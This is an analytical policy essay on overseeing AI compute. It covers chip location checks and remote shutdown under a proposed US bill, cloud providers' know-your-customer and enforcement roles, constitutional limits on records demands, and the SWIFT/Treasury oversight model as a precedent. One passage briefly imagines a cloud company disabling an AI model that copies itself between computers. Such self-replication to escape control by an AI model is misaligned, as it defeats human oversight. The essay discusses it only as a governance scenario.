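In March 2026 the chip companies' trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, recalled a different response from Nvidia, one of the association's members. He said the company's representatives privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

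Location checks alone would not prevent smuggling. Feldgoise expects them to give BIS leads and make smuggling more expensive, but considers the amount they would deter "unknowable". A chip must be running and connected to respond to a ping, so IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that ping checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, where much of the diversion could happen. BIS, which is already short of staff, would then have to follow up thousands of missing replies.

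An early warning would still be useful because BIS currently has no reliable way of knowing where a chip goes after its first export. If a batch stopped sending signals a month after delivery, investigators would know where to look. Inspectors could then visit, preferably unannounced. Smugglers have passed scheduled inspections by displaying replica servers that don't work, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. Rehman points out that the bill provides only for "periodic" inspections, which would give a dishonest owner time to prepare.

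### New security holes

Every tracked chip would need code that responds to the server. CSET compared three places to put it. Ordinary software is the cheapest but the easiest to tamper with. Dedicated hardware is the most secure, but manufacturers can't add it to chips they have already sold. CSET recommends firmware, the low-level code that runs a device, which companies can change with an update.

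The firmware would use the chip's secure enclave, an isolated area that protects keys and data even from the computer's own operating system, but some export-controlled chips don't have one. The R Street Institute objects that connecting the enclave to a worldwide tracking network would give attackers a new way in and defeat the enclave's purpose. Attackers could also flood the servers with traffic until compliant chips failed their checks, or interfere with network delays.

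The danger to the data inside the enclave is probably smaller than the R Street Institute suggests. Secure enclaves already sign messages to prove a chip's identity to distant customers, and a location check needs little more than another signature. The host computer can pass that signature on without giving the server any access to the chip's data. Supporters such as the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, similarly argue that a location check, unlike the Clipper Chip, doesn't require a key that decrypts anything. The Clipper Chip was an American encryption device of the 1990s with a built-in way for law enforcement to read users' messages.

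But firmware often contains mistakes, and a mistake here would affect a large share of the world's AI computing at once. The bill directs the Secretary to prioritise confidentiality and cybersecurity in developing later, "enhanced" mechanisms. It gives no equally direct instruction for the first mechanisms, although the Secretary must consult security experts about them. Independent testers could look for flaws before companies install the code, and publishing the code would let foreign customers check what it does.

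### From tracking to remote shutdown

A government that finds a stolen chip in China can do little about it, since Chinese authorities won't send it back and selling smuggled chips is legal there. An obvious next step would be to disable the chip. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal for the technology, already discussed locking or slowing chips remotely. Phone makers do something similar with stolen phones, and thieves have less reason to steal a device they can't use or sell.

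Supporters of the Chip Security Act answer that it contains no kill switch. Under its text, nothing in the Act "may be construed to direct the Secretary" to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing makes a device work only in certain places.) This wording means that the Secretary doesn't have to require a kill switch, but it doesn't forbid the Secretary to require one.

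Whether the act would allow a kill switch depends on how the law is read. The first mechanisms must verify whether someone has diverted a chip, and a kill switch doesn't do that, so a company would have a good argument that requiring one goes beyond the law. The argument is weaker for the enhanced mechanisms that could follow. Within two years, and then annually for three more, the Secretary must assess possible improvements, including any suitable method for "the prevention of unauthorized use" of chips. A lock that stopped a chip from running outside its approved country would fit that description well. The Secretary could then require the new mechanisms on exported chips within two years of the assessment, without further approval from Congress.

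Congress could settle the question by replacing "may be construed to direct" with "authorizes". Legislators might reasonably refuse, to keep the option of disabling chips that reach a hostile army. In that case they should debate remote shutdown as a separate power, with rules on who can order it and how owners could restore chips shut down by mistake. A foreign hospital or bank that relies on the chips would risk much more from remote shutdown than from a supplier knowing which country the chips are in.

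### China's questions to Nvidia

China has already reacted to the idea of tracking chips. At the end of July 2025, its cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator as saying American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology".

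Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor that would let someone access or control them remotely, and argued that kill switches would be a gift to hackers. Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported on the trackers that American authorities had hidden in server shipments. Nvidia told Wccftech that it did not install tracking devices in its products (*The U.S. Is Reportedly Adding Location Tracking Mechanisms to AI Server Shipments*, 2025). That was consistent with the Reuters report, since the authorities had placed the devices, but a customer who found one might not have cared who put it there.

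China produced no public evidence of a backdoor. It let the dispute grow just after Washington lifted its ban on the H20, and it later restricted imports of the chip. China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so the security concern may have been partly a pretext. The episode doesn't prove that tracking would drive away customers in general, because the controls are aimed at China and its government would probably object to any version of them.

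It does show how hard it is for a company to refute such an accusation. Senator Cotton had introduced his bill two months before, so Chinese officials could point to real American plans for tracking. If the act passes, Nvidia will no longer be able to say that its exported chips have no location checks. It will have to persuade customers that the chips report their location but can't do anything worse, and few customers can examine the firmware to check.

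Foreign buyers matter more to the American chip industry. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* discusses whether built-in controls would make foreign customers trust American technology less and help rival chipmakers. In Pew's surveys, more people abroad distrust the United States to regulate AI than trust it, which gives some reason for concern. However, chip buyers are companies and governments, not the people Pew surveyed, and many will accept conditions they dislike until a competitor offers chips of similar quality.

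Tracking could make sales easier. Officials sometimes refuse or delay exports to a country because they fear the chips will end up in China. If checks reduced that fear, officials could approve larger shipments, and a customer in Malaysia might well prefer a tracked chip to a two-year wait for an untracked one. The bill asks the Secretary to recommend changes to export rules that would allow these larger shipments. It also allows the Secretary to waive the requirements if they put American companies at an undue disadvantage, after giving Congress 30 days' notice. However, Shao (2026) argues in a law journal note that the act's vague language and weak enforcement could harm the industry without achieving its security aims.

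### Whether the data would stay with companies

Supporters of the act say it protects privacy by leaving companies in charge of the checks. The Center for AI Safety says agencies would get no live feed and "the data stays with companies unless there's a problem to report". Nvidia or another exporter would be the trusted intermediary, telling officials about suspicious chips and keeping the rest of the data to itself.

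The bill's text gives officials much more than that. Under its enforcement section, the Secretary "may" verify the owner and location of any covered chip abroad and keep a record of every such chip, including its location and current user. The Secretary may also require anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips to supply the information for the record. Officials could use these powers without a failed check or a suspicion of smuggling, and they would not need a new law or a later rule to collect the data from companies.

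A complete central record would help investigators because each company that handles the chips sees only its own part of the supply chain. The record could expose a reseller who buys from four suppliers and tells each a different story. Rehman wants it to be compulsory because it could also help countries verify a future treaty on AI. But it would also show the US government how much AI computing each foreign company and ministry has, and where. The government could use that information for purposes unrelated to smuggling, such as trade negotiations or choosing targets for espionage.

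Leaving everything to the companies is also risky. An exporter earns money from each sale and may lose a customer by reporting them, so it has a motive to treat a missing reply as a network fault. Huang's denial in May 2025 came when smuggling was, by Epoch AI's estimate, near its peak. Because exporters have this conflict of interest, someone else needs to check their work. The June version made reporting failed checks optional, and making it compulsory would be a modest start.

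As a middle course, companies could hold the routine results and officials could see only failed checks, plus a random sample of successful ones to confirm that companies report honestly. An official who wanted more would have to give a written reason and record the request in a log open to an independent inspector. This would slow some investigations, but smuggling schemes usually run for months, so a day's delay would seldom matter.

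Companies would have few ways to challenge officials' decisions under the bill as Huizenga drafted it. It carries over a provision of the 2018 export control law that exempts those decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its rules on judicial review. Judge Lin relied on the Administrative Procedure Act when she struck down one of the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic. A chip company could still argue that the Secretary had violated the Constitution or gone beyond what the statute allows, but not simply that a demand for data was unreasonable.

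The bill also keeps export law's confidentiality rules, which would protect customers' secrets from competitors and journalists. Congressional committees could still ask for the information. The Secretary must regularly report to them on which tracking technology to require, but the bill doesn't require the department to disclose how often officials search the record, or for whom.

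## Cloud companies as record keepers and enforcers for the state

A location check can confirm that a chip is in Malaysia, but only the cloud company operating it knows who is renting it. A government that wants this information can collect customer records itself, or leave them with the company and ask for particular ones as needed. Since 2023 researchers have proposed giving cloud companies a formal role in regulating AI, and US officials have tried several times to write such a role into law. Their latest attempt, a rule on Chinese customers, took effect in November 2026.

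### Four roles

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) proposes four roles for "compute providers", meaning cloud companies and other large-scale suppliers of computing power. Companies in other industries already play similar roles. Airlines check passengers' identities, keep records on them and refuse to let some board, and banks have similar duties.

| Role | What the company holds or does | What reaches the government |
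|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects data centres, and the models and data customers keep there, from theft and attack | Nothing |
| Record keeper | Keeps customers' details, bills and chip usage | Whatever a law or legal order requires |
| Verifier | Checks who customers are, what kind of work they run and how much compute it takes | Violations, and answers to a regulator's requests |
| Enforcer | Limits or cuts off a customer's computing | Reports of violations |

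The proposal treats keeping records and reporting them as separate duties. In many cases the company would hold the records and release them only under existing legal powers, such as a warrant. A regulator might require a report for every very large training run.

Cloud companies already have much of the data, because they bill customers by how many chips they used and for how long. Heim and colleagues think these records and basic technical measurements would probably reveal whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one. They would not show what data the model learned from or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. To check those things today, the company would need access to the customer's code and data.

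The enforcer's role is the most drastic. A cloud company might refuse to run an unlicensed model, or disable one that was copying itself from computer to computer. The company would follow rules set in advance, which should leave it less room to improvise.

Some developers own their data centres, so no cloud company stands between them and the state. Heim and colleagues want these developers to have the same duties as cloud companies, so that none can escape them by calling its computing "internal". But Google, for example, would then be keeping records on itself, and the regulator would again be relying on self-reporting.

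### Know-your-customer checks and the compute threshold

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes the identity checks in more detail. The cloud company would add up each customer's computing and carry out the checks before the total crossed a threshold, so most customers would notice nothing.

They suggest initially setting the threshold at the amount of compute that trained GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models of 2023. Outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the customer could do at most 7.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Chips rarely reach full speed in training, but even at 40% of full speed the total would be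 about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, still over the threshold. The cloud company can work this out from the bill, without looking at any code or data.

The government would review the threshold regularly. Better algorithms might justify lowering it, and better defences against misuse might justify raising it.

A customer above the threshold would have to provide proof of incorporation, a list of directors and a general description of its purpose. The people who own or control it would give their nationality, date of birth, home address and an identification number. The cloud company would keep these records and report only customers that fit a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Possible criteria include appearing on a sanctions list, unclear funding, a board with significant ties to a country of concern, and a request for far more compute than leading models usually need.

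The last two criteria could easily catch innocent customers. A director's ties to China may only be a post at a Chinese university, and whoever attempts the world's largest training run will always request an unusual amount of compute. A report would put a company's name and plans in a government file, although it is not a punishment.

Reporting rules for cloud companies could run into the same problems as those for banks. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 a day, so people began splitting their money into smaller sums to avoid being reported. A developer could likewise split a project among several cloud companies. The companies could detect this by comparing records, but antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other. Banks also largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000.

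### The rules that lapsed

The 2023 executive order on AI took up part of this idea. As Bernabei and colleagues describe, it required developers to report plans for training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and cloud companies to find out whether foreigners were using American data centres to train models.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed rules that would have required cloud companies to report certain training runs by foreign customers, along with each customer's name, address, source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. Lu (2025) points out in the law journal article *Compute Monitoring* that the draft applied to models that could help with "malicious cyber-enabled activity" and let the Commerce Secretary decide which models those were. The examples of such activity included generating misinformation. Almost any language model can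 write false claims, so the Secretary would have had wide discretion over whose training runs companies had to report.

The department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. The revocation removed the basis for reports on training runs, but the customer identification part also rested on an order from Trump's first term, which the revocation did not affect.

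A third attempt, the AI Diffusion Rule, came in the last days of the Biden administration. It was a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that also covered the export of some trained models. A cloud company could be liable for helping a customer break the rule, so in some cases it was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to send a model abroad (Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025)). The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

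### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November, a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced American chips could legally rent them in another country. This was legal because the Commerce Department, under its old guidance, did not consider remote access an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

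The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), narrows that gap. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre supplying significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if the data centre supplies those companies' foreign subsidiaries. A data centre that takes on such customers after receiving its chips must get its own licence. Exporters and data centres must therefore investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

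"Significant" means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed used in export law, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to linked data centres as a group. The limit equals roughly 760 H100s, which would need about two years to repeat GPT-4's training, so the rule reaches much smaller customers than Egan and Heim had in mind. They also advised against a complete ban on Chinese cloud customers, partly because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip. The rule does not impose such a ban, since officials will decide applications case by case.

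It exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that a website shows. This spares ordinary online business, but data centres will find the exemption hard to apply. Usage records may show whether a customer is training or running a model, but they are unlikely to prove that a Chinese social media company is training a recommender rather than a chatbot. The data centre will have to take customers at their word or ask to see what they are running.

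The government learns about these customers through the licence applications. Companies that want to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China also have to describe the buyer's know-your-customer procedures and list intended remote users in certain countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. So some of the information that the 2024 proposal would have collected from American cloud companies now reaches officials through export licences.

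It is unclear who is accountable for the November rule. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen before. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, two months after it took effect, but their comments go to the bureau, not to the officials who chose its terms.

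### When a demand for records is a search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, and officials usually need a warrant to search. It restricts only the government, so a cloud company that inspects a customer's files for its own reasons can tell the police what it found. But if the company searches mainly to help the government, courts treat it as the government's agent, and the Amendment applies.

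Lu uses cases about images of child sexual abuse to work out when a company that searches its customers' data is acting for the government. Federal law requires online companies to report such images that they find, but not to look for them. In *United States v. Miller* an appeals court therefore held that Google was not acting for the government when it scanned a customer's files. The 2024 proposal would probably have passed the same test, because cloud companies had to report only the training runs they knew about. A law that made them search customers' data for dangerous models would be different. Cloud companies are not known to do this now, so they would struggle to show a business reason for it.

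The Fourth Amendment applies to a government search only if the search intrudes on something the customer could reasonably expect to stay private. Under the "third-party doctrine," people lose that expectation for information they voluntarily give to someone else. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the police did not need a warrant to get a list of the numbers a man had dialled, because he had given those numbers to the telephone company.

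In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the third-party doctrine to records of a mobile phone's past locations. Phones create these records automatically, people can hardly take part in modern life without a phone, and months of location records reveal a great deal about a person.

Lu concludes that chip usage and payment records are like dialled phone numbers, so the government could probably demand them without a warrant. Encrypted models and training data are more like the contents of a locked case, because the customer has taken steps to hide them, even from the cloud company. No court has decided the point. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encrypting a text is like translating it into another language, which doesn't make it legally private. His critics answer that people can learn a language but can't guess a modern encryption key.

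*Carpenter* may help AI developers less than Lu hopes. The Court called its decision narrow, and the case concerned a person's movements. A record that a large company trained a model in March reveals little about anyone's private life. Her argument is stronger for training data, which may include medical or financial records. The Fourth Amendment also gives little protection to foreigners living abroad, and most American rules on cloud computing have been aimed at foreign customers.

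A cloud company's terms of service could weaken the protection further. One court held that a Microsoft customer had consented to a search by accepting terms that allowed the company to access his files. Other courts have held that customers keep their rights despite such terms. A government that wanted easier access could encourage cloud companies to rewrite their contracts, and few customers would read the change.

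### Forced decryption

Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers keep their own encryption keys. They also offer "confidential computing", which processes data in a sealed part of the hardware where the cloud company can't read it. A duty to inspect this data would force them to build a way around their own protections.

Lu argues that requiring cloud companies to report on AI models could violate the First Amendment, which protects people from being forced to speak as well as from censorship. Courts usually allow the government to require businesses to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts, so a duty to report the date and size of a training run would probably survive. A duty to judge whether a model might help criminals is more doubtful, because companies would have to give an opinion.

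Courts have treated some computer code as speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Lu argues that cloud companies' encryption also expresses their public commitment to privacy, so a law that made them write code to defeat it would force them to express the opposite. In her view, such a law would need to be narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose, and a backdoor into every customer's data would fail that test because very few customers are training dangerous models and those few could add encryption of their own.

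Her argument about speech is probably weaker than her argument about searches. Several scholars hold that code that only performs a function isn't speech. A locksmith who has to open a lock he advertised as unbreakable has let his customer down, but he doesn't seem to have expressed an opinion. If the courts agree, the main constitutional obstacle to forced decryption would be the Fourth Amendment, and a warrant could overcome it.

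### Why the Clipper Chip failed

Lu compares forced decryption to the FBI's 2016 dispute with Apple, but that dispute concerned a single phone. The Clipper Chip is a closer precedent for a permanent system covering every user.

The Clinton administration announced the chip in 1993. The National Security Agency had designed it to encrypt telephone calls while letting the police listen to them:

1. Each chip contained its own secret key. The government kept a copy in two halves, one at a Commerce Department agency and the other at the Treasury.
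2. At the start of a call, the chip sent a short block of data containing its serial number and a locked copy of the key for that call.
3. Officers with legal authority for a wiretap read the serial number and asked both agencies for their halves.
4. The two halves together unlocked the key for the call.

Using the chip was voluntary, and customers, especially foreign ones, had little reason to choose it when they could get encryption without a government-held key. The encryption method was secret, so outside experts could not properly test it.

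The chip also didn't reliably let the police listen to calls. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that a receiving chip accepted the block of data if a 16-bit check value was correct. There are only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could try random blocks until one passed. The call would still be encrypted, but the police would recover a useless key. A competent criminal could therefore have avoided the wiretap, while honest users would still have risked having their keys stolen or misused. Few people outside the government bought the chip, and the administration abandoned it within a few years.

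Splitting the keys between two agencies protected users against one dishonest official, but both agencies answered to the same President. A cloud company would be a more independent key holder, as long as it could refuse a request.

### What a private record keeper can protect

If cloud companies keep customer records and release them to the government one case at a time, officials can't browse them at will, and misuse becomes slower and easier to trace. A spy who breaks into a ministry will also find less there, although cloud companies are attractive targets too.

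A large company can also challenge the government in court. Amazon and Microsoft promise to hand over customers' content only when the law requires it, and Apple's resistance in 2016 shows that a technology company will sometimes fight a security agency in public. Foreign customers would have good reason to leave a cloud company that never resisted.

Leaving records with a cloud company can reduce a customer's legal protection. If a developer runs its own data centre, officials generally have to ask the developer for its records, so the developer knows about the demand and can object. If a cloud company holds the records, officials can go to that company instead. The customer may never find out, and the third-party doctrine may leave it with no constitutional right to object. The customer then depends on the cloud company's willingness to resist. Congress could fix this by requiring a court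 order for detailed usage records and notice to the customer, with a delay if notice would ruin an investigation.

### Pressure and government contracts

Officials don't always need an order to get a cloud company to drop a customer. In December 2010 Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks, which was publishing leaked American diplomatic cables, about a day after the staff of a Senate committee contacted the company. Amazon denied that the inquiry was the reason and said WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service. Amazon's account may be true, but terms of service are usually broad enough to give a company a reason when it wants one. Because there was no order, WikiLeaks had no government decision to appeal.

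The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing someone's speech on the government's behalf. But a customer has to show coercion, and there is little evidence of it if officials pressured the company by telephone. In the Pentagon case, Anthropic could at least point to public posts and a signed designation.

The largest cloud companies also depend on the government for business. In 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to share a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. They are four of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute. Taken literally, Pete Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic would have required Amazon and Google to stop renting computing power to the company. If they had obeyed at once, Anthropic could have lost most of its computing long before the government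 conceded that the ban had no legal basis.

These four companies also have some leverage because they are hard to replace and the Pentagon would struggle to punish them all at once. A smaller cloud company with one large government contract would have much less room to refuse.

### Customers who are also rivals

Cloud companies have their own interests in the developers they would be checking. Microsoft is a major partner of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. All three also develop models that compete with their customers' models.

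A cloud company with a stake in a developer has a reason to overlook its violations or explain them away as errors in the usage data, and it has a reason to exaggerate violations by a rival. Amazon reportedly called officials about Anthropic's safeguards before the June order. It was both an investor in Anthropic and a competitor, so outsiders could not easily tell whose interests the call served, though nothing shows that Amazon acted in bad faith.

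The records are valuable because they show when a rival starts a large training run and how much compute it uses. Cloud companies already see some of this, but a legal duty to analyse customers' work would give them a reason to look more closely. If they shared records to catch developers who split projects between providers, each company would also learn about the others' customers.

Heim and colleagues acknowledge that competition authorities in the US and the UK have investigated the ties between cloud companies and AI developers. They expect their proposal to have a limited effect on competition because it covers only a few very large customers. This narrow scope keeps down the cost to industry, but cloud companies are most likely to have a stake in those same customers.

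Some of these conflicts are manageable. A law could require cloud companies to set up a separate compliance team, bar it from sharing customers' records with sales staff or model developers, and log every time someone opens a file. It could also require officials to put their demands in writing. An outside inspector could then compare how a cloud company treated its partners and its rivals, and check how often it had challenged the government. SWIFT, a company that carries messages between banks, accepted similar outside oversight when the US Treasury used its records. An inspector would still have trouble detecting unrecorded favours that a cloud company did for officials.

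## Bank transfer records and the US Treasury: an intermediary with outside overseers

Since 2001 the US Treasury has searched international bank transfer records for signs of terrorist financing, and overseers from outside the US government now check every search and can block it. The records come from SWIFT, a bank-owned Belgian cooperative. SWIFT carries the messages in which one bank tells another whom to pay and how much, but it doesn't move the money itself. Its records therefore show who pays whom across much of the world.

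### From secret subpoenas to an agreement

Shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Treasury began ordering SWIFT to hand over messages stored in the United States. It used administrative subpoenas, which an agency can issue without a judge's approval, and called the operation the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program. SWIFT kept identical copies of its messages on a European and an American server, so an order for the American copy also covered payments between two European banks.

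The *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Los Angeles Times* revealed the programme in June 2006. According to the European Commission's *Commission report on the joint review of the implementation of the Agreement* (2011), the Treasury promised to respect a set of conditions when using European data after protests from data protection authorities and the European Parliament. According to the same report, Jean-Louis Bruguière, a French counter-terrorism judge, checked on the EU's behalf and concluded that the Treasury was keeping its promises and that the programme had helped prevent attacks in Europe.

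Europe gained real leverage only when SWIFT reorganised its servers. From January 2010, messages between European countries stayed in Europe. The research institute AICGS (2011) points out that this put them beyond the reach of American subpoenas. The Treasury now needed Europe's consent to obtain them. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement, and a revised one took effect in August 2010.

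### How a search works

The Treasury already required a stated link to terrorism for each search, and SWIFT already had its own overseers and outside auditors. The 2010 agreement added a check by Europol, the EU's police agency, and an overseer appointed by the European Commission. The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) describes how the combined system works:

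1. About once a month, the Treasury requests four weeks of messages from SWIFT, specifying the types of message and the regions it wants. It sends Europol a copy with supporting documents.
2. Europol checks that the request is necessary and as narrow as possible, which takes two days on average. If Europol approves, SWIFT must deliver the data.
3. The Treasury keeps the data in a secure facility, on a system with no connection to any other database.
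4. An analyst who wants to search the data must first enter the evidence linking the subject to terrorism.
5. The overseers check most searches as they happen and the rest within one working day. They can demand more evidence or block a search, and the Treasury shares no results until they have finished.
6. The Treasury deletes any message that no search has extracted within five years. The auditors watch the deletions, test security and report to SWIFT every three months.

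Every few years a team of Commission officials and data protection experts also reviews the whole system jointly with the Treasury.

### What the overseers stopped

The European Commission has published how often the overseers stepped in during three periods.

| Period | Searches | Queried | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 to December 2015 | 27,095 | 450 | 45 |
| January 2016 to November 2018 | 39,020 | 645 | 53 |
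| December 2018 to November 2021 | 29,807 | 697 | 114 |

Over all three periods, the overseers queried about one search in 54 and blocked about one in 450. The share they blocked nearly tripled, from 0.14% in the second period to 0.38% in the third. They blocked these searches because the search terms were too broad.

Such low rates could mean that analysts prepare carefully because they know someone is watching, or that overseers who work beside the same analysts for years have become too trusting. One way to find out would be to slip in an occasional test search with a weak justification and see whether the overseers catch it, but the Commission describes no such test.

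In 2022 the EU review team examined a random sample of 20 searches and found no violations. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because a sample of 20 would contain no violations about 5% of the time even if 14% of all searches broke the rules. The team also could not see some information in those files because it concerned ongoing investigations.

The overseers depend on the US government for security clearances. For part of the period from 2016 to 2018, the EU's overseer was still waiting for some clearances and could check some searches only after they had been run. SWIFT's overseers covered for it during that time, which is a practical reason to have more than one body appoint overseers.

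The auditors have missed at least one mistake. While they watched the Treasury move data to new storage, staff accidentally saved a copy of some messages that later passed the five-year limit. The Treasury discovered the mistake in September 2020 and reported it to the auditors, who watched the copy being deleted a week later. Analysts had not been able to search it.

A larger gap is that the five-year limit doesn't cover messages extracted in a search. Analysts open most of these for a few seconds and never use them, but the review team received no assurance in 2022 that the Treasury ever deletes them. The Treasury was working on software to fix this.

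The overseers also can't follow a search result once it leaves the Treasury. Between December 2018 and November 2021, the Treasury supplied 47,845 leads in response to European requests. It usually doesn't reveal the source of the information it passes on. The Commission's first review team heard of a European prosecutor who doubted the programme's value without knowing that it had supplied information in the prosecutor's own case. A defendant who doesn't know that a case began with bank records can't challenge the search that produced them.

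### Europol as a gatekeeper

Europol's check began badly. In March 2011 Isabel Cruz, who chaired the body of national data protection authorities that supervised Europol, told a European Parliament committee that the first four American requests were almost identical and too abstract for Europol to verify whether they complied with the agreement. American officials had persuaded some Europol staff with information given orally, and Cruz's inspectors could not find out what that information was.

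Several members of the committee were furious. According to the European Parliament's *SWIFT implementation report* (2011), the British Liberal Sarah Ludford compared Europol's role to "putting the fox in charge of the chicken coop". Timothy Kirkhope, a British Conservative, replied that the agreement was essential to fighting terrorism and that the inspectors' criticism was too vague.

Ludford had a point, because Europol uses the programme it is supposed to restrain. By 2022 almost half of the leads from all searches were going to Europol, so it had little reason to refuse a request. In the 20 months covered by the second joint review, Europol asked for more information three times but approved all 21 requests. The European Commission (2012) defended giving the job to a police agency, arguing that judging how narrow a request can be requires knowing what investigators need. Cruz wanted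 a judicial body instead. A court with expert advisers could have had both the knowledge and the independence, though it probably could not have reviewed a request within two days.

The requests did improve, and their supporting documents grew from 51 pages in August 2010 to 104 in September 2012, partly because Europol asked for more detail. The EU's data protection supervisor, which took over oversight of Europol in 2017, found that Europol handled the checks well overall (EDPS 2019). But the documents had become so long that Europol could easily miss a change from one month to the next.

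The EDPS also found that Europol had never seen the annual analysis that the Treasury used to justify its choice of countries and message types. No one checked that SWIFT and Europol had received the same request, so the Treasury could have sent SWIFT a broader one than Europol approved, by mistake or on purpose, without Europol noticing. There is no evidence that it did, and comparing the two documents would be an easy fix.

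Secrecy made it hard for anyone else to judge Europol's work. When a member of the European Parliament asked to see the classified part of a 2012 inspection report, Europol refused. The member complained to the European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly. The US government would not let O'Reilly read the report, and she had to close the case in 2014. She concluded that the United States in effect had a "veto over the democratic oversight of EU institutions".

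### The call for suspension and the problem of bulk data

In October 2013 the European Parliament called for the suspension of the agreement after the press reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency was accessing SWIFT's network directly. The resolution was not binding. After talks with the US government, the Commission said it had found no breach and left the agreement in force.

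If the reports were right that another agency took data from SWIFT by other means, the overseers could not have helped, because they work in the Treasury and see only its searches.

Another objection applies even if everyone follows the rules. The overseers keep each search narrow, but SWIFT has already handed over the records of huge numbers of people whom nobody suspects. In a 2013 passage quoted by the civil liberties group Statewatch, Europol's supervisory body described the data as "mostly of non-suspects" and left legislators to decide whether the transfer was proportionate. Its 2015 inspection was positive overall, but the *Sixth Activity Report of the Joint Supervisory Body of Europol* (2017) repeats the warning about a "massive, regular, data transfer".

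Outsiders cannot measure the size of this transfer because the Treasury reveals only whether the volume is rising or falling. It argues that exact figures would help terrorists work out which message types to avoid. However, it has trimmed its requests. In its evaluation for 2019 and 2020, it recommended dropping two message types and three countries or territories, while adding three others because of racist and ethnically motivated extremism.

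Supporters reply that the records have no effect on people whose names never come up in a search, and that bulk data lets analysts find a suspect's unknown contacts. European governments evidently find this useful, since they and EU agencies made 508 requests for searches in the three years to November 2021. The US government's privacy board praised the programme's design in 2020. But according to Propp, a specialist in transatlantic data law, the head of the EU's board of data protection authorities responded by calling for a review of the whole agreement. She described keeping the data for up to five years as "very problematic".

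### The record since 2021

The Commission does not appear to have published a joint review since 2022, so the public figures on searches stop in November 2021. They do not show how the overseers have fared under the second Trump administration, which has used other financial powers more broadly.

In June 2026 the Treasury widened a separate scheme, also created after the 2001 attacks, that lets banks share information about customers they suspect of money laundering or terrorist financing. Sweet (2026), in *Treasury expands bank data-sharing rules tied to Trump immigration crackdown*, reports that the warning signs now include a type of taxpayer number that many undocumented immigrants use. This is a clear example of scope creep, although the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the change "does not ask banks to become immigration officers". The Treasury made the change by issuing guidance,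 whereas using SWIFT's European data for immigration cases would break an agreement with the EU.

The strength of the limit to terrorism depends on how terrorism is defined. The Treasury office that gives final approval to the SWIFT requests also imposes sanctions. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action Against Violent Far-Left Terrorist Networks* announced the office's sanctions on Autistici Inventati, an Italian group that supplies digital services. There is no evidence that analysts searched for the group in SWIFT's data. If they did, an overseer would have to decide whether the sanctions were enough to establish a link to terrorism. The 2010 agreement has its own definition of terrorism, which gives the overseer some basis for refusing.

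### What would carry over to computing records

The European reviews don't cover AI, so their lessons apply to computing records only by analogy, and the analogy fits some parts of the system better than others. A law could let officials request cloud companies' records about large customers, with an overseer inside the agency checking each request.

The basic procedure would carry over well. Officials would first write down their reason, and nobody could use the records until the overseer had checked that reason. A small team managed this for about 830 SWIFT searches a month, and requests about the few customers who train frontier models would probably be rarer. A delay of one working day would seldom matter because large training runs take weeks or months.

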